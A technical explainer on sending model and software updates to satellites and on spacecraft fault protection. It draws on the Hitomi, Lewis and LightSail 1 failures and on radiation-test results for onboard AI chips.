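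Relays give an operator more contact time. A relay in geostationary orbit has a clear view of a satellite at 500 km for more than half of each orbit. If the relay also ran at 1 Mbit/s, sending the 4 GB model would take about ten orbits, or 16 hours, instead of two weeks. Laser links raise the data rate. At 100 Mbit/s, the same file takes just over five minutes.

A laser relay also makes the satellite depend on more equipment and people. The relay's operator has to keep the service running and grant time on it. Because a laser beam is narrow, the satellite needs working attitude control and enough power to keep the beam pointed at the relay. A tumbling satellite cannot do this, so operators still need a slow radio with wide-angle antennas. Any file they might need for a rescue should be small enough to send over that radio. Some laser terminals work in only one direction. The laser on Edge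 Node Lite's satellite sent data down, so it did not speed up uploads.

### An update, step by step

A careful update usually follows the steps below, though teams differ in the details. Suppose an operator wants to send a new 3 MB cloud detector to an imaging satellite over a 100 kbit/s link. The transfer takes four minutes.

1. The team tests the new file on a ground twin, a copy of the satellite's computer, using recorded pictures and simulated faults. The twin may differ from the real satellite, whose sensors have aged and whose settings may have changed since launch.
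2. The operator signs the file. A program calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and encrypts it with a secret key, so that the satellite can check who approved the file. A signature cannot show that the file is correct. It should also cover a version number, or someone could resend an old file that was validly signed but has a known flaw.
3. Ground software splits the file into numbered packets, perhaps 3,000 packets of 1 kB each. If the ground and the satellite disagree about packet size or numbering, the satellite assembles a scrambled file.
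4. The station sends the packets, and the satellite reports which ones are missing. The operator can send those on the next pass. If the satellite restarts and loses its record of what arrived, the transfer has to begin again.
5. The satellite checks the hash and signature of the complete file, and confirms that the file suits its hardware. Radiation can still damage the file afterwards, so the satellite should repeat the check each time it loads it.
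6. The satellite stores the new version beside the one that is running. This takes enough memory for both. An operator who overwrites the old version to save space loses the easiest way back.
7. The satellite switches versions, preferably early in a pass, when operators can watch. A power cut during the switch could leave it with no valid version selected, so the switch should consist of one very small change, such as a single stored number.
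8. Operators confirm that the satellite is healthy by looking at its temperatures, power use, memory and results. They can easily miss a fault in a function that has not run yet.
9. If the operators do not confirm the new version before a deadline, the satellite falls back to the old one. This fails if the timer is part of the new software and has the same fault, or if the new version has changed settings that the old version also uses.

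How satellites protect the copies they fall back to is a matter for the next section, and so is the design of the timers.

A flight in 2021 allowed a comparison between a satellite's computer and its twin on the ground. Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, tested a flood-mapping program on their own computers, then on the twin, and then ran it in orbit on Dauntless David, an ION satellite carrier built by the Italian company D-Orbit. ION carriers take small satellites to their orbits and can also host experiments. On the same large picture, the water maps from the twin and the satellite agreed over more than 99.99 per cent of the area. The running times differed more, at 1,091 seconds on the twin and 913 in orbit.

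The timing error was harmless here because the satellite was faster than its twin. A slower satellite could have caused a problem, because the mission allowed no more than 600 seconds of continuous processing. The team had designed the program to save its work near that limit and continue in the next session. A program without this feature might finish within the limit on the twin but run out of time on a slower satellite.

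Health checks have a similar weakness with neural networks, because a damaged network may keep producing answers. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026) describes tests in which researchers fired a radiation beam at an AI accelerator. Faults in the parts that move data and schedule work caused most of the system-wide corruption, while faults in the part that does the arithmetic mostly lowered the network's accuracy. A monitor that only checks whether the program is running would miss this loss of accuracy. After each update, the satellite could check for it by running the network on a few stored pictures with known answers and comparing the results.

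InnoCube's flash memory can hold several neural network files for its attitude controller, each with its own design and weights. Operators choose one by telecommand, so they can return to an earlier network without another upload.

Djebko and colleagues report that the InnoCube team also dropped one planned update for safety reasons. The satellite was more magnetic than expected, and one set of its electromagnets could not fully cancel this along one axis. The update would have run both copies of the attitude control computer at once so that the satellite could use the second set as well. The neural network worked despite the remaining magnetism because the team had trained it with errors of up to 25 per cent in the magnetic correction. An operator who can tolerate a fault may do better to leave it than to change the software that controls the satellite.

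### Making a model update smaller

The simplest way to make an update smaller is to send new weights and leave the rest of the software as it is. According to Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, the weights of the networks they considered take roughly 1 to 20 MB, much less than the complete software package. Their program ran in a container, a sealed package with the libraries it needed, and operators could point it to a new weights file with a command. Sending only weights also lowers the risk of new bugs, because the team has already tested the code that loads and runs the network.

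The hardware determines whether an operator can update a model by sending only a new weights file. Many satellites run neural networks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, even in orbit. Some FPGA designs can run several kinds of network and some accept new weights for one kind, but Antunes and Podobas also describe designs with the weights fixed in the circuit. To change the weights in those designs, the operator has to send a new configuration for the chip. Errors in the configuration can alter the circuit itself. On the most common type of FPGA, radiation can cause such an error by flipping a bit, and the error lasts until the bit is rewritten.

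Teams can also store each weight less precisely. Networks commonly use 32 bits per weight, so 16-bit weights halve the file and 8-bit weights cut it by 75 per cent. Ekelund and colleagues tried this on networks that use ion measurements to identify which region of space around the Earth a spacecraft is in, and accuracy changed by less than 0.6 percentage points. They then replaced an established network with a single-layer one that was up to 98.9 per cent smaller and matched its accuracy of at least 94 per cent.

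Such large savings probably depend on the task. Ion measurements from different regions of space may be easy to tell apart, while flood water is harder to pick out. In the ION team's tests on the ground twin, a one-layer model drew more ragged outlines of water than networks with several layers. For one full picture, its outline file was nearly twice as large as that of a five-layer network, so uploading a smaller model can increase the amount of data the satellite later has to send down.

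Another option is to retrain only part of a network. The early layers of an image network often respond to edges and textures, which may be useful for both the old task and the new one. A team can freeze those layers, retrain the last few and send only the weights that changed.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the whole network but restricts the form of the change. A network stores its weights in tables called matrices. Retraining turns a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW would normally contain d × k new numbers. With LoRA, ΔW = αBA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scale. Together, B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, which is far fewer than d × k if r is small. The operator sends B and A, and the satellite computes αBA and adds it to W₀.

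For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and r = 8, the operator sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The reduction is much smaller for small networks. InnoCube's hidden layers have 64 neurons each, so the matrices between them are 64 by 64. With r = 8, the update to each matrix would have 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096.

Zhang and colleagues developed a version of LoRA for hyperspectral images, which record tens or hundreds of colours in each pixel. Their method trains a second pair of matrices, passes it through a curved function and adds the result to the first pair. This makes training more flexible, and the team can merge the two pairs before sending them, so the upload is no larger than with ordinary LoRA. The table shows results on four sets of images for one of the three networks they tested. Accuracy is the share of pixels the network labelled correctly.

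| Images | No update | All weights retrained | Low-rank update | Numbers sent: all weights / low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas Valley | 92.0% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 161,700 / 27,700 |
| Pavia University | 93.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 70,300 / 16,300 |
| HyRANK-Loukia | 79.0% | 81.9% | 87.4% | 132,100 / 24,800 |
| WHU-LongKou | 84.2% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 127,000 / 35,200 |

The low-rank update was 3.6 to 5.8 times smaller than an update that retrained every weight, and it produced a more accurate network. One likely reason is that the team used few labelled pixels for each update, between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the total, and a network that can change all its weights may learn the quirks of such a small sample. The network with the low-rank update still did badly on some types of land cover. On the WHU-LongKou images, it labelled 90.3 per cent of pixels correctly, but its average accuracy across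 the nine types was only 67.6 per cent.

The method has not been tested in orbit. Zhang and colleagues measured a real satellite's link, but trained and tested the networks on graphics cards on the ground. Their test networks are also so small that the time saved hardly matters on that link. At 12 Mbit/s, sending all the weights for the Salinas Valley network takes 0.43 seconds, and sending the low-rank update takes 0.07 seconds. The difference would matter on a slow radio running at 9.6 kbit/s, where the full set takes about nine minutes, longer than the longest pass above 10 degrees, and the low-rank update takes about a minute and a half. It could also matter for much larger networks, which the study did not test.

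Unlike a complete file, a low-rank update must be added to exactly the weights that the team used on the ground. If the satellite has fallen back to an older model, or radiation has altered a stored weight, the update will produce a network that nobody has tested, even if every packet arrived intact. The satellite should check the hash of its old weights before applying the update, then test the new network before using it.

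### Retraining with data from orbit

Teams often need to update a model because they trained it on pictures that differ from those the satellite takes. On Dauntless David, the difference was very large. The team had trained its flood model on images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 bands of light, including infrared, at a resolution as fine as 10 metres. Dauntless David's camera resembled a webcam, with three colours, no calibration and a resolution of about 1 km. When the team ran a three-colour version of the model on the camera's pictures, the output was mostly random noise.

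The team first tried to avoid collecting new training data. It adjusted the colours of the pictures to match and retrained the model on Sentinel-2 images blurred to the camera's resolution, but neither worked well enough. It then downloaded four pictures from the ION's camera, and people marked the water, land and cloud in each. The team cut the pictures into 5,048 overlapping tiles and retrained the networks on the ground. To check the results, it repeatedly trained on three of the pictures and tested on the one left out.

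Each upload had to be smaller than 500 kB, which ruled out the larger networks, two of which took 15 MB and 8.3 MB even at 16 bits per weight. The team chose a five-layer network of about half a megabyte, which best balanced accuracy and size, and sent its compressed weights to the satellite. In orbit, the new model mapped water well on a picture from the camera, although it marked some water where there was none in a corner that the lens had darkened. The flight showed that operators can repair a model that is useless at launch, but the team had only four labelled pictures, too few to learn much about how the model would handle deserts, ice or a low Sun.

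A later ION, SCV004, did some of the training in orbit. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023) describes its use of RaVAEn, a network that turns each small tile of a picture into a short list of numbers. The team had trained RaVAEn on the ground and kept its weights frozen. The satellite trained only a small classifier that used those numbers to decide whether a tile showed cloud. This needs few examples and little computing, because RaVAEn has already condensed each tile. The team presented the test as a step towards satellites that recalibrate their own models.

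ESA used both ways of changing a model on its OPS-SAT satellite. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes a public ESA competition to develop image classifiers that could run on OPS-SAT, as well as early work on training in orbit. According to Lupu and colleagues, OPS-SAT also carried out the first retraining of an onboard model with live flight data. The models trained on board included some for detecting faults in the spacecraft, where a mistake could be worse than one in a cloud filter. If a sensor slowly fails while a fault detector keeps learning from it, the detector may learn to treat the faulty readings as normal.

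### Why a model trained in orbit is harder to validate

A team that trains a model on the ground can test it on thousands of images, investigate odd results and reject it before sending it to the satellite. If the satellite does the training, the new weights exist only in orbit at first, so the team must either download them for a full test or rely on whatever tests the satellite can run.

Downloading a small network's weights is often practical. Edge Node Lite's Moon network had 6.5 MB of weights, which would take about half a second to send over a 100 Mbit/s downlink. The satellite could keep using the old model until the team approved the new one. However, approval can take several passes, so a satellite that trains itself to react quickly to a fire or a failing sensor would lose much of the benefit.

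Tests on board rely on few labelled examples, because people on the ground usually supply the labels. Edge Node Lite's final test used eight pictures. If a team scored each picture simply as a pass or a failure, a model that passed all eight could still have a failure rate as high as about 30 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The team would need about 300 passes in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

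A retrained network can also get worse at tasks it used to do well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that has learned to recognise smoke over forests may get worse at recognising it over cities. A common remedy is to keep some old examples and include them in the retraining, but Zhang and colleagues point out that hyperspectral images are so large that a satellite may not have room to store them.

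The result of training a model in orbit may depend on when the satellite is in sunlight. *PAseos Simulates the Environment for Operating multiple Spacecraft* (2023) presents a simulator that includes limits on power, temperature and communication. In a simulation of several satellites training a model together, the timing of their contacts and passages through the Earth's shadow affected the model's accuracy. Satellites with identical software could therefore end up with different models, and the team would have to test each model separately.

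### How an update helped destroy Hitomi

JAXA launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray telescope, on 17 February 2016. It broke apart in orbit on 26 March, during initial checks and trial observations. It carried no neural network. A false estimate of its rotation made it turn slowly away from the Sun. Its emergency response should have corrected this, but it used faulty thruster settings that operators had sent up 27 days earlier, and it spun the telescope until it broke.

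Hitomi needed new thruster settings after it extended a long boom with X-ray detectors at the end. The boom moved mass away from the satellite's centre, so a given push from the thrusters would turn it by a different amount. On 25 February JAXA and a company that supported its operations agreed to recalculate the settings. The pre-launch operations plan did not include this task, and the two sides did not share details of which settings would change and how.

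The settings were a table of numbers that converted a requested turn into a firing time for each of four thrusters. One software tool calculated the table, and an operator typed the values into a second tool that prepared the file for the satellite. The first tool marked some of the values with minus signs, but the second tool required them as positive numbers. The operator, who was doing this job for the first time, did not know that and entered six values with the wrong sign. Neither tool had a manual, and both were meant for the experts who had developed them.

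JAXA explains the effect with simplified numbers. In its example, the computer requests a turn of size 100 in the negative direction around one axis. Thrusters 2 and 4 should produce this turn, while thrusters 1 and 3 would turn the satellite the other way.

| Thruster | Correct firing time | With the wrong sign | After the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
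| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A fuel-saving step subtracted the smallest of the four firing times from all of them, which normally works because firing all four thrusters equally produces no turn. With the wrong signs, the smallest time was −100, and subtracting it raised thrusters 1 and 3 from 0 to 100, so the satellite would turn in the wrong direction. The same happened for negative turns around the other two axes, while positive turns still worked. If Hitomi was already rotating in the positive direction, any attempt to slow the rotation would therefore speed it up.

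A simulation should have revealed this. One of the company's operators asked another in person to run the simulator, but did not make clear that the new thruster settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that the check had been done. On 28 February an operator sent the settings to the satellite. Hitomi normally turned with its reaction wheels rather than its thrusters, so nobody noticed anything wrong.

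The false rotation estimate began after a planned turn on 26 March (all times are Japan Standard Time). Hitomi tracked its orientation with gyroscopes, whose small errors add up, and a star tracker, which measures orientation directly by recognising stars. The software compared their readings to estimate the gyroscopes' error. After each turn, it restarted this estimate with a setting that made it react strongly to new measurements, so that observations could resume sooner. The estimate would jump at first and then settle as star data came in.

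At about 04:10 the star tracker locked on and then lost its lock, probably because too few bright stars met its default threshold. The error estimate froze at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was almost still, but its software calculated that it was rotating at about that rate and used the wheels to counter the rotation. This made the satellite actually rotate, at about 22 degrees per hour.

The star tracker had recovered by 04:14, but its readings now differed from the software's calculated attitude by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference would pass 1 degree in under three minutes. The designers had set the software to use its own calculation instead of the star tracker's readings when the two differed this much, so that occasional bad readings would not disrupt observations. The software therefore rejected the correct readings for hours. Hitomi had a second star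 tracker, but the team had not finished adjusting the pair and was using only one.

A Sun sensor could have revealed the error, but the designers did not use it to detect a wrong attitude. It measured accurately over only 20 degrees, and Hitomi could normally point up to 30 degrees from the Sun, so they feared that it would trigger needless shutdowns and interrupt observations. The fault protection instead calculated the Sun's direction from the software's attitude estimate, so it did not detect that the estimate was wrong.

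People on the ground also had a chance to intervene. The last pass over the main station ended at 03:13, nine minutes before the turn was due to finish. Overseas stations then received telemetry on three passes, at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. The telemetry showed a wrong attitude, unusual temperatures and, on the two passes in sunlight, low power. The team was using those stations only to measure the satellite's distance and did not respond to the anomaly.

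Meanwhile, the wheels were storing more and more momentum. Hitomi's electromagnets should have removed it, but they relied on the false attitude estimate and did not work properly. During the last pass, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, close to their limit of 120. A few minutes later they exceeded it, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used its thrusters. In this mode, the satellite should have turned until it found the Sun, pointed its solar panels that way and waited for commands.

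Up to this point, Hitomi had been turning at 0.006 degrees per second, or one rotation in more than 16 hours. According to JAXA, parts of the satellite would break off at between 90 and 150 degrees per second, depending on the part and the axis. The safe mode's thrusters, using the settings from 28 February, spun it up to such speeds within about half an hour. Both solar panels and the boom broke off. US trackers found 11 objects, and a telescope in Japan later recorded a brightness pattern that repeated every 5.2 seconds. JAXA gave up trying to recover the satellite on 28 April.

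The agency had no telemetry after 10:04, so its account of the last half hour comes from simulations with the faulty settings. The simulated spin was fast enough to break off the solar panels, which agrees well with telescope observations. The frozen estimate and the rejected star data are better established because they were recorded directly in the telemetry.

Hitomi would probably have survived either mistake alone. If the thruster settings had been correct, safe mode should have turned the satellite toward the Sun and held it there until controllers could help. The satellite would not have needed to enter safe mode that day if its rotation estimate had been correct, though the faulty thruster settings would have remained on board until the next emergency.

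This delay makes updates to emergency functions dangerous. Errors from a faulty cloud detector usually appear in the next few pictures, and the operator can restore the old version, but a faulty safe mode setting can pass every health check for weeks because normal operation never uses it. Reverting automatically unless operators confirm the update by a deadline does not help either, since they will confirm it if the satellite seems healthy. For Hitomi, the old settings would have been less accurate for the extended satellite, but probably much safer.

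Some precautions would have been easy. The satellite could have rejected any table with a negative value, because a thruster cannot fire for a negative length of time. Someone who knew this rule could also have spotted six minus signs in a printed table. Neither check would work well for a neural network, which may have thousands of positive and negative weights whose individual values mean little to a reader. A team would have to judge a new safe-mode network by how it behaves in tests.

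After the accident, JAXA adopted a rule for changing attitude control settings in orbit. Operators should normally use settings that the team verified before launch, and should send any others only after testing them in a simulator or something comparable. Tests of an emergency function have to simulate the emergency. Simulating Hitomi's safe mode would have shown the thrusters making the satellite spin faster, but simulating its ordinary observations would not have, because those used the wheels.

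## How a satellite protects and restarts itself

A satellite in low Earth orbit may have to survive a fault for hours before anyone on the ground can help. Until then it relies on fault protection, the onboard functions that detect a failure, isolate the failed part and bring the satellite to a state in which it can survive. Some of these functions are simple circuits and others are programs. Most satellites carry several because each misses certain faults.

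### What goes wrong on board

A single energetic particle can disturb a chip in several ways, called single-event effects. In an upset, the particle leaves charge that flips a stored bit, and rewriting the bit corrects the error. In a functional interrupt, the particle disturbs a control circuit, and the whole chip stops or malfunctions until it is reset. In a latch-up, the particle opens a path for a large current. This current can burn out the chip and keeps flowing until the power is turned off.

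Radiation also wears chips out slowly. *The START mission* (2026) describes a small satellite that would climb through the radiation belts to observe the asteroid Apophis. Its electronics can tolerate a total dose of 80,000 rad, and the design needs at least 3 mm of aluminium shielding to stay below that. A well-shielded satellite in low Earth orbit may absorb only about 150 rad a year, so sudden faults are usually the greater worry.

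Some faults have causes other than radiation. A program can hang because it is waiting for a reply that never comes or because a file has grown too large. Bad sensor data can also cause software that is running normally to take the wrong action, as when Hitomi tried to cancel a rotation that was not happening.

### How often radiation causes faults

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a fault-tolerant AI chip, estimates that memory in low Earth orbit has around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bit flips per bit per day. At that rate, a gigabyte of memory would have about four bit flips a day, while the 256 kB in InnoCube's attitude control computer would have about one every two and a half years. Real rates vary with the type of memory, the shielding and the Sun's activity.

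Google has tested one of its large AI chips, the Trillium TPU, in a proton beam. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report the average dose between faults in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The table converts these doses to yearly fault rates for a chip in constant use, at the 150 rad a year they expect behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium.

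| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | About 17 rad | 9 |
| Memory error that the chip detected but could not correct | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Crash of the host computer, from its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
| Crash of the host computer, from its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |

One chip would therefore give a silent wrong result about every six weeks, and its host computer would crash about every 17 months. The chip's memory began to show irregularities only after 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad expected in five years. Google considers the rate of silent errors probably acceptable for running models but says their effect on training needs more study. The beam contained only protons, but in orbit heavier particles that deposit more charge also hit satellites.

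In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) examined silent errors more closely. They put a commercial board in a proton beam while it ran Linux and an image classifier. The classifier received the same ten pictures repeatedly in random order, in blocks of 100. In one block it labelled the first 61 correctly and then answered "bird" for the remaining 39, although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

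The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The program was still running, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. The run of "bird" answers ended only when the test software reloaded the chip's configuration, as it did after every block. The next block failed to start, so nobody knows whether the reload had fixed the fault.

The board also stopped working seven times. Restarting a program was enough in two cases, and four needed a reboot or board reset. In the remaining case, the board would not start until the team turned off the beam and cut the power. A very rough conversion with Google's figures suggests that such a board would stop once every two or three years in orbit. All the faults occurred under a wide beam that also covered the board's memory chip, which had no error correction. A narrower beam caused none, but the team used it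 first, so the comparison does not prove that the memory chip was to blame.

Storage can fail too. Before Edge Node Lite flew, the Aerospace Corporation tested solid-state drives with protons. Lupu and colleagues expect the chosen model to have 0.5 functional interrupts a year at about 500 km, each requiring the host computer to be switched off and on. They put the chance of permanent failure at about 10 per cent after two years. If the estimate applies to a drive in constant use, the chance of an interrupt during the payload's 45 hours of use in its first year was about 0.3 per cent, so its clean record is weak evidence of the drive's resistance to radiation.

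*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work that found two common AI chips, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, suitable only for short missions in low Earth orbit. CogniSAT-6 carries a Myriad X and was still running JPL's experiments 17 months after launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) assumes that chip failures, latch-up and mechanical faults would remove about 9 per cent of a large orbital data centre's computing capacity each year. No such data centre has flown long enough to check that figure.

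### Layers of protection

The first protection is error-correcting memory, which checks data whenever the computer reads it. It stores extra check bits with each word of data, typically 8 for every 64, so that a circuit can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. In some chips, the circuit corrects only the copy sent to the processor and leaves the stored bit wrong. Memon and colleagues saw one address reported in nine blocks, possibly because a single flipped bit had not been rewritten.

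Satellites therefore scrub memory, which means regularly reading every word and writing back the corrected version before a second bit in it flips. Suppose a gigabyte of memory has four random bit flips a day. Without scrubbing, the chance that two of them land in the same 64-bit word within five years is about one in five. Scrubbing daily reduces that to about one in 10,000.

Scrubbing cannot prevent one particle from flipping two neighbouring bits at once. *Safe-NEureka* notes that this is more common in chips with smaller transistors. Error correction protects only stored data. In Google's test, most silent errors came from the chip's logic and its small working memory, and the main memory's error correction did not flag them. Designers can run each calculation on three circuits and take a majority vote, but this needs about three times the hardware. It may also fail if all three circuits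 depend on one scheduler, because a fault there can spread to all of them.

Processors protected against radiation are slower than commercial ones and often have less memory bandwidth and less software to choose from, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites use radiation-hardened versions of two commercial chips, but it rules out hardening for affordable AI computing in orbit.

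A watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer when it runs out. Working software resets the timer regularly, so it runs out only if the software stops. A watchdog would not have detected the problem with the 39 birds, because the classifier never stopped. It can also miss a hang if the program that resets the timer keeps running after the main program freezes. A better design resets the timer only after every important program has reported that it is running. The timer also needs its own clock, or a fault that freezes the processor may stop the timer too.

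Limit checks, such as those in InnoCube's Safety Cage, compare telemetry with fixed ranges. Waiting for several bad readings in a row prevents one corrupted number from causing a shutdown, but slows the response. The checks also depend on accurate sensors. If a battery's thermometer sticks at 20 °C, the battery can overheat while the reading stays within limits. A second thermometer would reveal a disagreement, but the satellite would need a third to identify the faulty one.

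If switching off one device is not enough, the satellite enters safe mode. It turns off everything it can do without, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its receiver on and waits for instructions. Safe mode cannot protect the satellite from faults in what safe mode itself relies on, such as the wrong thruster settings on Hitomi. Thummala and colleagues add that safe mode puts survival ahead of detailed observation, so operators may have little data to help them find the cause.

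A satellite in safe mode could wait forever for commands if its receiver has failed, so it has a command-loss timer. Every valid telecommand resets the timer. If none arrives for a set period, perhaps one to several days, the satellite tries other ways to restore contact. It might restart the flight computer, switch to a backup receiver or change antennas. The timer can also run out because a ground station has closed for repairs, so a short period causes needless restarts, while a long one delays recovery from a broken receiver. Commands from an outsider with the command keys would also keep resetting the timer.

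If a satellite can still receive signals but its flight software doesn't respond, operators can use hardware-decoded commands, which ECSS calls high priority commands. A circuit behind the receiver compares incoming bits with a few fixed patterns. When it finds a match, it sends an electrical pulse straight to a switch, which might reset the flight computer or cut power to the payload. These commands work only during a pass and only if the receiver has power. Because they only operate switches, they can turn a computer off but cannot correct a wrong number in a table of settings.

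Power cycling means cutting the power to a device and restoring it. It stops a latch-up and clears functional interrupts that an ordinary restart does not. A current sensor can trigger it automatically, and for a latch-up the sensor has to act quickly, because power cycling cannot repair a chip that has already burned out. Power cycling erases working memory but leaves storage unchanged, so a damaged file will still be there when the computer starts again.

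To recover from damaged software, the satellite needs a protected copy of tested software, called a known-good image. A small startup program checks the normal copy's hash and counts failed starts. After perhaps three failures, it loads the protected copy instead. Edge Node Lite had a snapshot for this purpose, and its file system also kept two copies of each critical operating-system file so it could repair one from the other.

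A known-good image still contains any bug it had at launch, and it may not work with settings that have changed since. If the startup program is damaged, the satellite cannot load either image. Thummala and colleagues note that cheaper satellites often lack a second image. They also warn that operators may struggle to tell whether a recovery has removed the fault or only got the satellite running again.

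### An AI computer hangs while turning a satellite

Suppose a small imaging satellite circles the Earth every 94 minutes, with 66 minutes in sunlight and 28 in shadow. It uses 20 watts normally and 6 watts in safe mode, and its panels supply 40 watts when they face the Sun. The battery holds 80 watt-hours and is 90 per cent full.

An AI computer in the payload is tracking a wildfire and sends the bus a pointing request every second. At 10:00, just after the satellite enters sunlight, a particle interrupts the computer's storage drive, and the computer hangs. The last attitude it requested leaves the solar panels edge-on to the Sun, so they supply no power. With good protection, the satellite recovers quickly.

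| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | The bus has received no pointing request for five seconds, so it turns the panels back to the Sun. |
| 10:00:30 | The payload's watchdog runs out and restarts the AI computer, which cannot start because the drive does not respond. |
| 10:02:00 and 10:03:30 | The second and third restarts fail. |
| 10:05:00 | A separate microcontroller cuts power to the computer and drive for ten seconds. |
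| 10:06:40 | The computer starts from its known-good image. The bus ignores its pointing requests until an operator approves them. |

Now suppose a small program on the AI computer keeps running during the hang. It repeats the last pointing request every second and keeps resetting the watchdog. The bus receives requests on time and the watchdog never runs out, so the panels stay edge-on and the satellite draws all 20 watts from its battery.

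At 11:12 the battery falls to 60 per cent, and a limit check starts safe mode and switches off the payload. The satellite is in shadow until 11:34 and needs another four minutes to point its panels at the Sun. By then the battery is at about 57 per cent. It charges at 34 watts and is back to 90 per cent by about 12:25, 15 minutes before the next shadow.

Without that limit check, the battery would be flat at 13:36. If the last pass over the ground station ended at 9:55, the operators would next have contact with the satellite at about 11:29, when the battery would be at 53 per cent. If they did not find the fault and send a command during that pass, their next chance would be at about 13:03, 33 minutes before the battery went flat. If the satellite did not come within range of the station on that orbit, the battery would run out before they could send a command. A command-loss timer set to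 24 hours would run out long after the battery did.

A satellite can sometimes recover from a flat battery. If it drifts until sunlight reaches its panels, and its power system can start unaided, every computer on board restarts. Galaxy 15 restarted in much the same way in 2010 when its battery ran down. However, a battery may not survive being fully drained and then left in the cold.

### Lewis relied on an untested safe mode

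Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite that TRW built for NASA, reached a temporary orbit 300 km up on 23 August 1997. Its safe mode was supposed to keep its panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) concluded that a flaw in this mode caused the loss of the satellite, and that the operators made the flaw fatal by relying on it and not watching the satellite closely.

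The operators had a warning on 25 August, when they lost contact for two orbits and then found Lewis pointing 28 degrees away from the Sun with its battery 43 per cent discharged. They did not know why. They put the satellite into safe mode, saw that it was stable for four hours with a full battery, and left it untended for about 12 hours. There was only one crew, and no ground station was available for seven hours each night.

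In safe mode, Lewis used thrusters to keep one axis pointing at the Sun. It relied on a single gyroscope that measured rotation only around the other two axes, so it could start to spin around the Sun-facing axis without detecting it. That was also its intermediate axis, the one that is neither easiest nor hardest to turn around. An object spins steadily around its easiest or hardest axis, but a spin around the intermediate axis tends to become a tumble.

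A small imbalance between Lewis's thrusters probably started the spin. As the motion spread to another axis, the thrusters fired more and more to resist it. The processor was programmed to shut the thrusters down if they fired excessively, so it disabled the main set and switched to the backup processor. The backup thrusters then fired excessively too, and the software disabled them. Lewis ended up turning about twice a minute with its solar panels nearly edge-on to the Sun.

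The battery was about 72 per cent discharged when the operators returned, and 82 per cent discharged by the next pass, which lasted about five minutes. The operators enabled the backup thrusters and commanded three one-second pulses to slow the spin. The satellite carried out only the first pulse, because the operators had addressed the other two commands incorrectly. They never regained contact, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere on 28 September.

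TRW had simulated safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours. It had adapted the simulation from one for a simpler satellite, which pointed a stable axis at the Sun. The simulation left out thruster imbalance and initial spin, and assumed conditions in the final orbit, where drag was lower. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes and also left out the imbalance. Engineers on a commercial satellite with a very similar design had found the instability by analysis and used more than one gyroscope.

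The thruster shutdown, which may be a sensible response to a thruster that keeps firing, worked as programmed but made matters worse. Lewis needed thrusters to face the Sun and had no other safe response once both sets were off. Ground stations were available again when the spin began, so staff on duty overnight could have seen it while the battery still had charge. But TRW had chosen a single crew to save money, and NASA's managers learned of this only after the failure.

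### LightSail 1 waited eight days for a restart

LightSail 1 was a CubeSat that The Planetary Society launched on 20 May 2015 to test a solar sail. Every 15 seconds it transmitted a short telemetry message and added the data to a file. *Software Glitch Pauses LightSail Test Mission* (Davis, 2015) explains that the software on the satellite's main control board could crash when this file reached 32 MB. The board's manufacturer had fixed the bug in a later version of the software, but LightSail 1 was running the old one.

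The team learned of the bug on 22 May and prepared a fix to upload on the next pass, but the satellite stopped transmitting before then, a little over two days after launch. By 26 May it had passed over its two ground stations 37 times, and the team had sent restart commands on half of those passes without success. A frozen processor accepts such a command only sometimes, but a reset decoded in hardware would not have depended on the processor.

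The LightSail team could now only hope that a particle would restart the computer by chance. Most CubeSats known to the team at Cal Poly, the university that ran one of the stations, had restarted within their first three weeks. *For LightSail Test Mission, Waiting is the Hardest Part* (Davis, 2015) gives LightSail's orbit as 355 to 702 km high. That would keep the satellite up for about six months, so the LightSail team had time to wait.

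On 30 May LightSail transmitted again, ten minutes short of eight days after its last message. Its timers showed that it had restarted within the past day (Davis, 2015, *Contact! LightSail Phones Home after 8-Day Silence*). The restart may have been caused by a particle or by one of the restart commands the team had been sending. A 24-hour command-loss timer could have ended the silence a week earlier if it ran on a separate circuit from the frozen processor.

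The restart emptied the file but did not remove the bug, so the team had about two days before the satellite could freeze again. It considered scheduling more restarts to gain time while it tested the fix. The fix would send the data to a place where Linux discards it.

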